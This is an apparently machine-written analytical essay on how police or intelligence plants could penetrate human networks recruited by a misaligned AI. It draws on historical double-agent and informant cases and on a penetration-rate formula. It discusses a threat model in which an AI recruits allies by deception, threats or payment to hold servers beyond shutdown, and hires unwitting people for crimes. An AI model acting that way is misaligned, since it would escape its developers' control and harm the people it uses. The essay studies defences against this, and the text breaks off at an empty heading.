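# Prospects for counterintelligence penetration of human networks recruited by AI systems

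## Why a recruiter of strangers may be recruiting plants

Counterintelligence means studying hostile intelligence services and clandestine groups and protecting against them. One of its oldest methods is penetration, which means getting a person inside the opposing network to report on it or quietly interfere with it. Police do the same to gangs and terrorist groups. Writers on AI safety have suggested that a network of people recruited by a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also be a target. Such a system would need people for whatever it could not do from a computer. It would probably have to find them among strangers online, and some of those strangers might work for the police.

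*The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) describes the tension human recruiters face between the need for personnel and the risk of infiltration. A militant group must admit new people to replace its losses, but if it takes every willing person, it will sooner or later take an informer, who may harm the whole organisation.

From here on, "recruiter" means the person, organisation or AI system that brings people in. "Handler" means whoever directs them afterwards, often the recruiter. An "operative" is anyone who carries out tasks for a handler, whether or not they know what the tasks are for.

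### How recruiters find, test and direct people

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* describes the six-step recruitment cycle that CIA officers are taught. The officer spots someone who might be useful, assesses what that person has access to, develops a relationship, and makes the offer. The officer then trains the new agent, sets tasks and hears reports, and eventually hands the agent to a colleague or ends the contact. During the three steps before the offer, the officer may ask for something nearly harmless, such as an office's internal telephone directory. According to Burkett, people like to stay consistent with what they have already done, so a small favour makes a larger one easier to ask for. These early meetings also give the officer several chances to judge the person.

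Volunteers choose their recruiter instead of being chosen. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, describes "walk-ins", people who turn up and offer their services. Most are disturbed, are inventing their information, or work for the other side. But many of the most valuable agents on record also began as walk-ins, so intelligence stations keep seeing them. An online recruiter that advertises paid work is always in this position, because everyone who answers the advertisement is a walk-in.

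Militant groups face a harsher version of this problem, which Hegghammer analyses as a trust game in which the candidate knows whether he is loyal and the recruiter does not. The recruiter first locates candidates (outreach), then tries to separate genuine recruits from impostors (screening). Good screening relies on signs that a genuine recruit can give but an impostor would find too difficult. Declarations of support are not such signs because anyone can make them.

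Hegghammer studied the branch of al-Qaida that fought in Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s. The group ran websites and printed its editors' email addresses in its magazines, and would-be members wrote in. Yet Hegghammer, who compiled information on 260 people from the group's publications and other sources, found no account of anyone joining online. The leaders apologised for turning down offers that came over the internet and told the senders to form their own groups. Hegghammer presumes that the leaders could not verify, at a distance, signs of trustworthiness that are hard to fake. *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, which covers Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011, also reports that distrust was high and direct recruitment was rare, and that trust fell further as policing increased. These groups could lose a great deal by admitting one wrong person, and a recruiter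 that cared less about losing its people might have accepted the risk.

### Informants, undercover officers, double agents and dangles

A plant is anyone inside a network who secretly works for the authorities or for an opposing service. If a police officer applies under a false name to be a smuggling network's driver and gets the job, the network has taken on an undercover officer. A plant can also be an informant, a real member or associate who reports on the network under his own identity. For example, a driver who has moved packages for a year might start talking to the police after an arrest or a quarrel over money.

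The term "double agent" comes from contests between intelligence services and means an agent whom one service believes it runs but whom its opponent controls. A double agent is more closely directed than an ordinary informant, who may only report. The double agent keeps accepting tasks from the deceived service while following the opponent's instructions about what to tell it. Begoum, in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a declassified CIA article from the early 1960s, excludes people who peddle or invent information on their own account, because no service runs them even though they cheat the recruiter. By the same reasoning, somebody who takes an online recruiter's money and does nothing is a nuisance but not a plant.

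One way to penetrate a rival's network is with a "dangle", the term in CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* for a person whom one side makes accessible to a foreign agency in the hope that the agency will recruit them. A dangle can be an officer with an invented past or a civilian with a real career, and in both cases the recruiter believes the choice was its own. Begoum describes a patient form called the "stake-out", in which a service works out which citizens of a third country its rival would most want, recruits some of them first, and waits for the rival to approach them. This method depends on guessing what the rival is looking for, and a recruiter that publishes its tasks removes most of the guesswork.

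Begoum also describes agents who were genuine when they joined. The opposing service detects them later and offers them work as doubles, usually under some duress. Screening at recruitment could not have exposed them, because they were not yet working for that service.

### Why an AI would want people, and what it would know about them

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, answers the objection that a system without a body cannot be dangerous. In its scenario, which Karnofsky presents as speculative, AIs are vulnerable because people can switch off the servers they run on. To avoid this, AIs would need property and computers that appeared to belong to someone else. They might recruit human allies to provide these through deception, threats, profitable advice, or a promise of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. An ally could rent a building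 and fill it with servers, and the authorities might have trouble noticing because the building would officially be human property.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes more ordinary needs. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with limited supervision) can hire people through freelance platforms for physical and sensory tasks, such as driving cars, moving objects, meeting other people or reporting whether food smells bad. These workers may not know that they are helping with a crime. Such hiring is no longer hypothetical, since *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace built for it.

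The AI deals with its recruits entirely through a screen, by what Krook lists as messages, forms and a final payment. It can read what an applicant writes, look up records, and inspect a photograph sent as proof of finished work. A video call would add a face, but that too would arrive as data. The AI could ask one operative about another, but would then have to trust the first. Mulligan argues that convincing forgeries make it rational to trust electronic messages less than meetings, but that advice was for human officers, who can still arrange a meeting. Mulligan also cites a laboratory system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, but it used faces, gaze and head movements, none of which a text exchange contains.

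An AI would also run different risks from a human recruiter. Hegghammer notes that a militant who approaches the wrong stranger may be arrested, which is a strong reason to approach few strangers. An AI can't be arrested, though it might lose an account, some money or its secrecy after a bad approach. It could also talk to many more people. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, predicts that AI will manage hundreds of recruitment conversations at once. So an AI might well have more recruits than a human network and know less about each of them.

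### The arithmetic of penetration

How badly plants would damage such a network depends on the share of plants among applicants, the accuracy of screening, and how much one plant can learn or change. The first two determine how many plants get in.

Let p be the share of applicants who are plants. Screening has two error rates, so it needs two numbers: s is the share of plants that it catches, and f is the share of genuine applicants that it wrongly rejects. The penetration rate q, the share of plants among the people whom the recruiter accepts, is then

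q = p(1−s) / (p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f))

The numerator is the number of plants who pass screening, and the denominator is the number of all applicants who pass. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are plants, and screening catches 80% of plants and wrongly rejects 20% of genuine applicants. It stops 8 plants and admits 2, and it rejects 18 of the 90 genuine applicants and admits 72. The network then has 74 members, 2 of them plants, so q is about 2.7%.

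That looks like a good result for the recruiter until the network grows. If each recruit has the same chance q of being a plant, and the recruits are independent of one another, the chance of at least one plant among n recruits is

1 − (1−q)^n

If each recruit has a 2.7% chance of being a plant, the chance of recruiting at least one plant is 13% for 5 recruits, about one half for 25, and 94% for 100. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the inputs are illustrative.

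| Plants among applicants (p) | Plants caught (s) | Genuine applicants rejected (f) | Penetration rate (q) | Recruits for an even chance of at least one plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no screening | no screening | 10% | about 7 |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 2.7% | about 25 |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | about 100 |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 0.25% | about 275 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% | about 3 |

The share p matters as much as the quality of the screening, and the authorities can raise it a good deal by sending more people. A recruiter that nobody has noticed may face almost no plants at first and a great many a month later, after one applicant has shown the advertisement to the police.

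General suspicion does not help the recruiter much. If screening still catches 80% of plants but rejects 60% of genuine applicants, q rises from 2.7% to 5.3%, because the recruiter has rejected more genuine applicants and kept the same two plants. If it rejects both groups at equal rates, q equals p. The checks need to distinguish plants from genuine applicants, which is why Hegghammer puts so much weight on signs that are too hard for impostors to fake.

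Independence is the weakest assumption here. Recruits bring friends, and a plant may vouch for other plants. If 25 recruits arrive in five groups of five, each made up entirely of plants or entirely of genuine people, and the average q is still 2.7%, the chance of any plant falls from one half to 13%, but a network with any plants has at least five. An AI recruiter might also produce clusters. If one model screens every applicant, a false story that works once will probably work again, and the authorities can reuse it.

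The formula counts only the plants present at entry, so it leaves out Begoum's agents who changed sides later. If 5% of the genuine recruits in the first example eventually agreed to work for the police, the share of plants would rise from 2.7% to 7.6%, and the chance of at least one among 25 people would rise from about one half to 86%. When recruits are strangers who do not know what they are working on, more informants may come from these later changes of side than from plants at entry, because an operative who begins to wonder about the packages can go to the police at any time.

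The argument so far depends on how many people the AI needs, which is an open question. Karnofsky thinks that a fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a very large population of AIs. A handful of loyal tenants might be enough, and a group that small could easily include no plants. If the plan needed hundreds of couriers or technicians, some of them would almost certainly be plants.

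### What one plant can learn or change

A network with one plant in it may still succeed. According to Begoum, a double agent can always report on his mission and on how his handler treats him, and he may also learn the service's methods and the names of other members. He normally can't learn its larger plans, and if the service keeps him at arm's length, Begoum thinks the penetration is unlikely to yield much. An AI would keep nearly everyone at arm's length by default. An operative who has exchanged forty messages with an account and received three payments can hand over the messages and the payment details, but may not know of any other operative.

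A plant can do more than gather information. In Begoum's account, the controlling service can pass information through a double agent, first to build up his standing and then to deceive the other side. It can also use him to steer the other side towards unimportant objectives, waste its resources or sow dissension in its ranks. Some CIA officers long doubted that this was worth the effort. John Ehrman, who worked in the agency's Counterintelligence Center, wrote in 2009 that double agents and dangles usually did not yield enough information to justify running them. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, retracts that judgement and calls it totally wrong. After studying many more cases, including several in which the CIA was the victim, he concludes that a well-run operation can be "devastating to the target service".

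The two judgements are compatible, because the damage depends on the plant's role. A courier who carries one parcel can compromise only that parcel. Karnofsky's ally, whom the AI sought out to protect itself from shutdown, rents the building and holds the servers in his own name. If he is a plant, the police have access to the building and can copy the servers or switch them off whenever they choose, even if he knows nothing about the AI's plans.

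## Intelligence services whose agents were nearly all under enemy control

Several times in the twentieth century, an intelligence service recruited dozens of agents in hostile territory and later learned that nearly all of them worked for the other side. In the penetration formula, this means the share of plants among applicants was close to 100%, and screening helps little at that level. If 95 of every 100 applicants are plants, checks that catch 80% of plants and wrongly reject 20% of genuine applicants still produce a network in which 83% of the members are plants.

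The deceived services did check their agents, often by comparing one agent's reports with another's. Comparison works when the agents are independent. If other agents confirm a true report 90% of the time and a false report 10% of the time, one confirmation multiplies the odds that the report is true by nine. But an opponent who controls all the agents can have them tell the same story. They then confirm false reports 90% of the time too, so a confirmation doesn't change the odds.

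### The Trust

By 1921 the Bolsheviks had won the Russian civil war, and more than a million of their opponents had gone abroad. Some of these émigrés still hoped to bring down the Soviet government, and they needed people inside Russia. *The Trust* (Roth, 2025) describes how the Soviet secret police offered them an organisation there, the Monarchist Association of Central Russia, which claimed to have infiltrated the Soviet government and to be preparing to restore the monarchy. It posed as a credit association and used business terms as code, with "the Trust" meaning the organisation and "competitors" meaning the communists.

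Writers disagree about how much of the Trust was real at the start. *The 'Trust' the History of a Soviet Provocation Operation* (Wraga, 1950) attributes its creation to the secret police. Wraga had headed the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, one of the services that the Trust deceived. According to a footnote to the article, however, émigrés' own attempts to get into Russia did as much to create the Trust. *The Trust Lives! Moscow Uses Early Soviet Cheka Operations as Model* (Goble, 2025) describes a mixture of some genuine opponents and many police agents, with the police in complete control.

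The Trust's representative abroad, Alexander Yakushev, was a real monarchist whom the police had turned. He had been an official under the tsar, worked for the Soviet trade commissariat, and did not hide his dislike of the Bolsheviks. In Wraga's telling, Yakushev stopped in Tallinn in 1921 to discuss a divorce with the husband of a woman he wanted to marry. The two men got on well and talked politics, and the husband described the conversation in a letter he sent by ordinary post to monarchists in Berlin. The secret police obtained a copy and arrested Yakushev, and a tribunal sentenced him to death. His cellmate, Eduard Opperput, was secretly a police agent. After months awaiting execution, Yakushev hated the careless émigrés who had put him there, and he agreed to work against them. According to Roth, accounts of his recruitment vary, but most include coercion.

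In November 1922 Yakushev travelled to Germany and told his story to the émigrés' monarchist council, which believed him. Three representatives of General Pyotr Wrangel, the exiles' most influential military leader, questioned him harder. Wrangel's intelligence chief asked how so large a conspiracy could survive in a country full of secret police, and Yakushev replied that he was out of touch with conditions in Russia. A political adviser found the story too well rehearsed and took him for a police stooge. The third, the journalist Vasily Shulgin, believed him. The two doubters were right, but their judgement protected only Wrangel, who never met anyone from the Trust. The council appointed representatives in several capitals to deal with the Trust, which from 1923 also built up relations with Polish, British, Estonian and Finnish intelligence.

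The Trust could offer proof of its authenticity that looked too difficult for an impostor to produce. It had "windows" in the Soviet border through which its people could cross. In August 1925 it brought the brother of N. N. Bunakov, a sceptical émigré representative in Helsinki, out of Russia for a reunion, and Bunakov dropped his resistance. Hegghammer's theory recommends this kind of sign, because a private swindler could hardly have got a man past the border guards. But the guards worked for the same police as the Trust, so the crossing was easy to arrange.

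The secret police used these channels to send feed material, which is true, false or mixed information that a plant passes to the recruiter on the authorities' behalf. A "Disinformation Bureau" wrote the material and included enough accurate detail to make it credible. The main message was that communism was already fading, so émigrés should give up terrorism and foreign governments should not attack.

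The police also used invented organisations to draw particular enemies into Russia. Boris Savinkov had organised assassinations under the tsars and then fought the Bolsheviks. He would not have trusted monarchists, so the police invented a separate group of "Liberal Democrats" who asked him to come home and lead a rising. He crossed the border in August 1924, and the police arrested him almost at once. Sidney Reilly, a celebrated British agent who had warned Savinkov not to go, crossed through one of the Trust's windows in September 1925, expecting to stay a few days, and never came back. Shulgin went that December to look for his missing son. His hosts gave him a tour of the supposed underground and suggested that he write a book about Russia's revival. They also offered to edit it, so the secret police vetted *Three Capitals* before it appeared in 1927.

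That April, Opperput fled to Finland and announced that Soviet intelligence had controlled the Trust from the beginning. Goble thinks the Soviets almost certainly exposed the Trust themselves, and that the exposure helped them more than the operation had, because it discredited every émigré who had believed in it. Roth leaves Opperput's motives open. Soviet authorities said they had executed him that summer after a failed sabotage raid, but according to one report he was working as a Soviet agent in China a year later.

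How far the victims were fooled is also disputed. The historian Richard Spence, whom Roth quotes, argues from the secret police chief's papers that later Soviet writers exaggerated the success. Spence holds that Savinkov had little faith in the Trust and Reilly had none, and that the Trust never controlled the émigrés' activities. Roth replies that the two men walked into the trap anyway. On either view, their doubts did not save them, because they acted as if the organisation might be real.

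### Germany's agents in Britain

During the Second World War the British did much the same to Germany, but with individual agents. MI5, the British security service, caught most German spies soon after they arrived and made the useful ones choose between cooperating and standing trial for their lives. The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided what they should report. The British executed more than a dozen other spies, and one agent, known as Jan Willem Ter Braak, stayed free for months before killing himself in Cambridge in 1941, so *How Russia Put The XX To The U.S* (StrategyPage, 2016) slightly overstates Britain's success when it says that Britain turned every agent Germany got into the country. Still, J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired the committee, concluded that Britain had in effect run the German espionage system in the country,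 and captured German records gave no reason to doubt it.

The agents had to send many true facts to keep the Germans' confidence, so MI5 chose ones that were harmless or would arrive too late. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard with the code name Garbo, wrote to the Germans about the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. The letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them, so Garbo looked well informed without giving anything away. He and his MI5 handler, Tomás Harris, also invented more than twenty sub-agents. German intelligence paid for this network and treated its members as separate sources, although the two men were writing all the reports in London.

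In 1944 the Allies used these agents to protect the landings in Normandy. The deception plan, Fortitude South, presented an imaginary American army group in south-east England, apparently ready to cross to the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. Two double agents, Garbo and a Polish officer code-named Brutus, reported parts of this story, and dummy equipment and false radio traffic supported them. On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come at Calais. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. It is hard to say how much Garbo influenced this, because German commanders already expected a landing at Calais, which made the double agents' job easier.

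The German checks failed for several reasons that recur in later cases. Brutus's reports supported Garbo's, and the reports of Garbo's imaginary sub-agents supported each other. German aircraft could seldom photograph southern England by then, so the Germans had little outside evidence to compare with the reports. The officers who ran the agents owed their standing, and sometimes comfortable postings in Madrid or Lisbon, to having sources in Britain, so they had little reason to look for proof that those sources were false. The British could also see which stories the Germans believed, and correct the ones that aroused suspicion, because their codebreakers were reading German intelligence messages.

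### British radios in the Netherlands

German counterintelligence ran Britain's agents in the Netherlands during the same period that MI5 was running Germany's agents. The Special Operations Executive (SOE) trained Dutch volunteers for sabotage and sent them home with radios. In March 1942 the Germans arrested one of its operators, Huub Lauwers, in The Hague. Hermann Giskes, a German military intelligence officer, persuaded him to keep transmitting, which Lauwers agreed to do because he had a way to warn London. SOE operators put deliberate mistakes into their messages as a security check, and leaving them out meant the operator was in enemy hands. Lauwers left them out, but London answered as usual and announced the arrival of another agent.

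Germans met that agent as he landed, and met most of those who followed. Each new prisoner brought a radio and codes, so the capture of one operator led to German control of more than a dozen radio links. The Germans called the operation the *Englandspiel*, or England game. They captured more than fifty agents in about twenty months, most of whom died in German camps.

London missed other signs besides the absent security checks. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed that the Dutch agents never sent a message that London could not decipher. Frightened agents coding in hiding often made mistakes, so Marks suspected that these operators were working calmly under supervision. SOE also asked for one of its leading agents, George Jambroes, to return and report in person, but the replies always gave a reason he couldn't. In August 1943 two prisoners who knew that the Germans controlled the network,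 Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped and made their way to Switzerland. Giskes used one of the captured radios to tell London that the Gestapo had turned the two men, and when they reached England, the British locked them up for a time. Giskes ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, unencoded message.

The security check failed partly because genuine operators often forgot it, and SOE officers had got used to excusing them. The Dutch section also had a strong interest in believing in its network, which appeared to be one of SOE's successes. Messages from the captured radios corroborated one another, as the reports from Garbo's sub-agents did. When two escaped prisoners provided an independent source, London judged them partly by those messages.

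### The CIA in Cuba

Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence, drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna in June 1987 and gave himself up to American diplomats. *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, by the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, reports that he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion was a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the start, and Cuban intelligence had turned the others later. The double agents' fabrications had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

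Castro then publicised the operation himself. That July, the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reported that Cuban television had shown film of Americans picking up bags and marking benches in woods outside Havana, unaware that anyone was watching. Ten of the double agents appeared at a press conference. One had been recruited in Spain in 1976 and another had a medal from the CIA.

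The published totals for Cuba differ because they count different things. The ten were the people Cuba put in front of reporters. Cuban television identified 27 double agents, and Painter gives the same number in *How the CIA burned its fingers*. Aspillaga's total was larger because he also knew of agents Cuba had not shown. Coffey (2012), in *Castro's Secrets*, a review of the book of that name by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, puts it at more than four dozen. The time spans are harder to reconcile. Anderson and Van Atta wrote of more than two decades, which fits a count from 1961. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) gives "almost three decades", which fits a count from Castro's victory in 1959. The figure of 40 years that is sometimes given can't be right for what Aspillaga disclosed, because he defected only 28 years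 after Castro's victory.

Nearly all of the CIA's agents in Cuba before 1987 were probably plants. The film and the captured CIA radios were real, and Aspillaga told much the same story as the government he had betrayed. Still, both Castro and a defector with something to sell had reasons to exaggerate, and a former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald in 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer. The conclusion also doesn't extend to later years. Cossío reports that José Cohen, a former Cuban intelligence officer, described a secret network that worked against Castro between 1987 and 1994, when Cohen himself was spying for the United States.

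Cuban intelligence used both dangles and agents it had caught and turned. One defector explained that when his service learned which person a CIA officer was interested in, "we'd beat them to the punch". Begoum had described this tactic, the stake-out, two decades earlier. All ten people at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA, though Cuba presumably chose its most heroic cases to present.

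Meeting agents outside Cuba did not help the CIA much. The Cubans described contacts in Spain, Panama, India and Japan, far from Cuban police, but the agents stayed loyal to Cuba. Paying them did not help much either. By one defector's estimate, 95% of Cuba's agents worked unpaid because they believed in the revolution, and they could accept the CIA's money without changing their minds. The agency also underestimated its opponent, so it did not look hard. Latell recalls that nobody there imagined a small country could run a world-class intelligence service.

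Besides sending false reports, the double agents may have drawn information out of the CIA. Coffey recounts Latell's argument that in 1963 a man whom the CIA expected to kill Castro was already working for Castro. The man asked for proof that top American officials supported the plot. The CIA sent Desmond FitzGerald, who ran its Cuban operations and was a friend of Robert Kennedy, to meet him. If Latell is right about the man's loyalty, the CIA confirmed to Castro that the Kennedys wanted him dead.

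### East Germany and Fischer's count

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, discussed the Cuban failure alongside others in a 2016 article, which the Washington Free Beacon summarises in *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Fischer counts nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union, and argues that the agency took on double agents "on an industrial scale". If about 50 of them were Cuban, the other two countries had about 50 between them.

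Fischer's account of East Germany relies a good deal on former East German intelligence officers. Markus Wolf, who ran the country's foreign intelligence service, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in East Germany had either been turned or worked for his side from the beginning. His service had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and it sent him double agents. Two officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, wrote that they had never managed to place an agent inside the CIA but had detected every CIA operation on East German territory. Spymasters' memoirs deserve some suspicion, but former CIA leaders support these accounts. Robert Gates, a former director, said that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said that the failure had lasted more than twenty years.

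Much less is known about how the CIA tested its East German agents. Fischer's general explanation is that its officers rarely managed to recruit targets they had chosen themselves, so they depended on volunteers, and that recruiting agents advanced their careers. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, similarly said that officers refused to believe the other side controlled their agents, "particularly when promotions were involved". Officers had no career incentive to expose their own agents, because they would lose a recruit.

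In East Germany, Wolf could therefore decide what the CIA knew. According to Fischer, the agency had no warning of the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in 1989 it learned from cable television that the Wall was coming down. Satellites and intercepted messages still gave it some information about East Germany, but such sources reveal little about what a government intends, which is what the agency most needed agents to find out.

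### Real agents in the Soviet Union

Fischer's argument is weakest for the Soviet Union. The blog post *Well that was fast…* (2016) quotes him as believing that Adolf Tolkachev, whom the CIA considered one of its best agents, was also a double agent. Fischer points to another agent, EASTBOUND, who sold similar information about military radars. He writes that EASTBOUND was a double agent according to Soviet and East German accounts. In a letter to The Washington Times (2015), he called Tolkachev a figment of the KGB's creation and the CIA's imagination.

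The evidence against this is strong. Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* draws on the CIA's own files. Tolkachev, an electronics engineer in Moscow, approached the agency seven times between January 1977 and March 1978. Headquarters repeatedly refused to answer, fearing that he was a dangle. It agreed to contact him only in February 1978, after he had twice passed it samples of secret information, the first about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. He gave his full name and workplace the next month. His material matched everything the United States already had from photographs and intercepted communications, which gave the CIA the kind of independent confirmation it lacked in Cuba. Military analysts said his reports had saved them up to five years of research and development.

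The KGB would have had to give all of this away on purpose, and its officers were afraid to release even much less. According to Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the agency's secrets to Moscow from 1985, no one in the Soviet military wanted to approve even worthless documents as bait, in case a superior later called it treason. At a Politburo meeting on 25 September 1986, the head of the KGB told the Soviet leaders that Tolkachev had been executed the day before and that he had handed over "very important military-technical secrets", according to a transcript the National Security Archive (2016) published in English. Mikhail Gorbachev remarked on how well the Americans had paid him. The KGB had no obvious reason to keep up a hoax against the CIA in a private meeting of its own government.

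Ames's own case also counts against the broad claim. Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, a study in the CIA's journal, notes that in June 1985 Ames sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen people who were really spying for the United States. Moscow would have had no reason to buy those names if it had already controlled all of these agents.

Fischer's claim is better supported for the period after those arrests, because they removed the genuine agents and left the plants. Suppose a service has twelve genuine agents and three plants, and a traitor gives away the twelve. The penetration rate rises from 20% to 100% even though the opponent has added no plants. The KGB did add more, partly to stop the CIA from looking for a traitor in its own ranks.

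The KGB's best false volunteer was Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer whose job was to supervise surveillance of the CIA's staff in Moscow. In May 1987 he passed the CIA's Moscow chief a packet of documents on a night train and offered to spy. A month later he warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers. They appeared over the following months, which made his warning look accurate. He also supplied a correct list of the agents the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986, and blamed the losses on brilliant KGB surveillance and careless American work.

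CIA officers were suspicious of Zhomov from the start, but they had an informal rule that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles, because one might really defect. The rule came from a 1971 study of earlier cases, in which it had held. Ames probably told the KGB about the rule, and the KGB then broke it. The CIA could not interview Zhomov at length in Moscow, and he decided when contact took place. When counterintelligence officers wanted to ask him harder questions, some managers worried that he would take offence. He gave vague answers to the questions that did reach him.

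By 1990 the handful of people at headquarters who knew about the case were holding informal votes on whether he was genuine, and he won about half of them. A KGB defector had contradicted his story of a failing marriage. The CIA arranged to smuggle him out through Estonia that July, but he did not turn up. According to the Free Beacon, the CIA paid him about $1 million, but Orleans considers that figure unproven.

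Zhomov's reports also apparently led the CIA to reject information from Sergey Fedorenko, a Russian academic who was on its side, as possible KGB material. The agency had made that mistake on a larger scale before. Until 1974 its counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, assumed that almost every Soviet volunteer was a plant, and the 1971 study found that most of those he had condemned were probably genuine. The reaction against Angleton then made officers so trusting that they accepted bad agents, and the agency had not become much better at telling them from good ones.

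In 1995 the CIA admitted that it had been passing on tainted intelligence since 1986. Double agents had supplied the data for 35 reports, and another 60 came from sources that the CIA suspected Moscow of controlling. Some of the false information reached Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton. According to Fischer, the agency defended itself by saying that even controlled agents had provided some good intelligence. Zhomov's list of lost agents was one example, but the KGB had included it so that the CIA would take its false explanation of the losses seriously.

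## Informants in the American Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan

Police rarely control a whole network the way Cuba controlled the CIA's agents, but the FBI placed many informants in the American Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan in the 1950s and 1960s. The usual estimates are that about one in six party members and one in five Klan members were informants, though neither figure is well supported.

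### Counting informants in the Communist Party

The estimate of informants in the Communist Party comes from Jack Levine, a former FBI agent who wrote about the bureau in *The Nation* in 1962. According to Time, Levine counted nearly 1,500 informants among 8,500 members, or about 18%. The Spectator (1962) gave his estimate as at least 1,500 out of 6,000, or 25%, and noted that he had spent only a year in the FBI. The membership totals are doubtful too. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, former agent Wesley Swearingen said that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover raised or lowered the party's membership figure depending on whether people were praising or criticising him.

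Levine's figure of 1,500 also looks high compared with a later FBI total. Counsel for the Church Committee (1975), a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, reported that the bureau had 1,731 domestic intelligence informants in 1971. This total covered every group the bureau was watching but excluded informants in a separate programme in black neighbourhoods. The party was a more important target in 1962, so 1,500 is possible, but Levine may have included people who reported on the party without belonging to it.

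Hoover's secret briefings support the general picture but do not establish the number of informants. Shaheen (1975) forwarded them to the FBI for declassification in *Senate Select Committee Request*. In November 1958 Hoover told the National Security Council that the bureau had trained selected informants to start arguments inside the party, and that many had risen to higher positions. He told a congressional subcommittee that informants had penetrated the party at all levels. Hoover was praising his own programme, but at least one case supports his account. From 1958 to 1977 the FBI ran two brothers, Morris and Jack Childs, as informants inside the party's leadership. Morris travelled to Moscow as the party's envoy, and Jack collected the money that the Soviet Union sent to the party.

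Levine predicted that informants would soon capture complete control of the party, but they never did. Gus Hall, who became the party's leader in 1959, kept the post for four decades and stayed loyal to Moscow for as long as the Soviet Union existed. The FBI knew a great deal about the party's dealings but did not choose its policies.

### One Klansman in five, or one in seventeen

The Klan figure comes from a question Senator Richard Schweiker asked FBI officials on 2 December 1975. Schweiker said that in 1965 the Klan had some 2,000 informants among roughly 10,000 members, and that 70% of that year's new members were informants. He believed these were the FBI's own figures or estimates. They may have come from a September 1965 memorandum by Hoover on penetrating the Klan, which was also among the papers Shaheen forwarded.

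James Adams, a senior FBI official, replied that the 2,000 included informants on all "racial matters", and that the bureau had tried to reconstruct the share of Klan members who were informants and got about 6%. Later accounts have often attributed the senator's figure of one fifth to the FBI. MuckRock's *FBI leadership claimed Bureau was “almost powerless” against KKK* uses that figure in its headline, although the article also reports Adams's 6%.

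Hoover had reason to overstate the number of informants in 1965, when the White House was pressing him to show results against the Klan, and Adams had reason to understate it in 1975, when the FBI was under attack for having too many. Still, Adams's explanation is plausible, because 2,000 informants in the Klan alone would have exceeded the bureau's total for all domestic groups in 1971. The true share was probably much closer to 6% than to 20%.

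Adams did not address the 70% claim, but it is hard to reconcile with his figure. Six per cent of 10,000 members is 600 informants. Even if all 600 had joined in 1965, they would have been 70% of the new members only if fewer than 860 people joined that year. But according to FBI figures quoted in *From White Supremacy to White Power* (Drabble 2007), the Klan groups had grown to between 14,000 and 15,000 members by 1967. The claim might be true of a particular Klan group or of a few months, but there is little reason to accept it for the Klan as a whole.

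Even an informant rate of 6% makes a conspiracy risky. If informants were spread at random, a local group of 25 would have a 79% chance of including at least one, and a squad of five would have a 27% chance. At a rate of 20%, the chances would rise to over 99% for the group and 67% for the squad. In practice, the FBI directed its informants towards the squads that carried out the violence.

### How the FBI got so many people in

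Both organisations wanted members and let strangers apply. The largest Klan group, the United Klans of America, was legally incorporated, held public rallies and published a newspaper. Its leader, Robert Shelton, had long thought of the FBI as an ally against communism. According to Drabble, even after a hostile congressional inquiry in 1965 and 1966, Shelton said that agents did not need to infiltrate the Klan because they could fill out an application and would be welcome.

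The Church Committee's *The Use of Informants in FBI Domestic Intelligence Investigations* (1976) describes how the bureau either recruited outsiders to join a group or approached people who already belonged. Informants earned about $100 a month on average, and the most productive earned $300 to $400. The FBI budgeted more than $7 million for its domestic intelligence informants for 1976, over twice what it planned to spend on informants against organised crime.

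The FBI also screened its informants by checking their police, military, employment and credit records. Every six months, it reviewed how much of each informant's reporting other sources had confirmed. Comparing sources was more useful to the FBI than to the CIA in Cuba, because the Klan and the party did not control all of the FBI's sources.

Some informants also rose quickly. An informant who is paid to attend every meeting and who volunteers for office may look like an ideal member. In 1973 the FBI sent Mary Jo Cook into the Buffalo branch of Vietnam Veterans Against the War. She told the Church Committee that she could attend national meetings only as an elected representative, so she had to become one of the branch's leaders.

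### Hunting for informers

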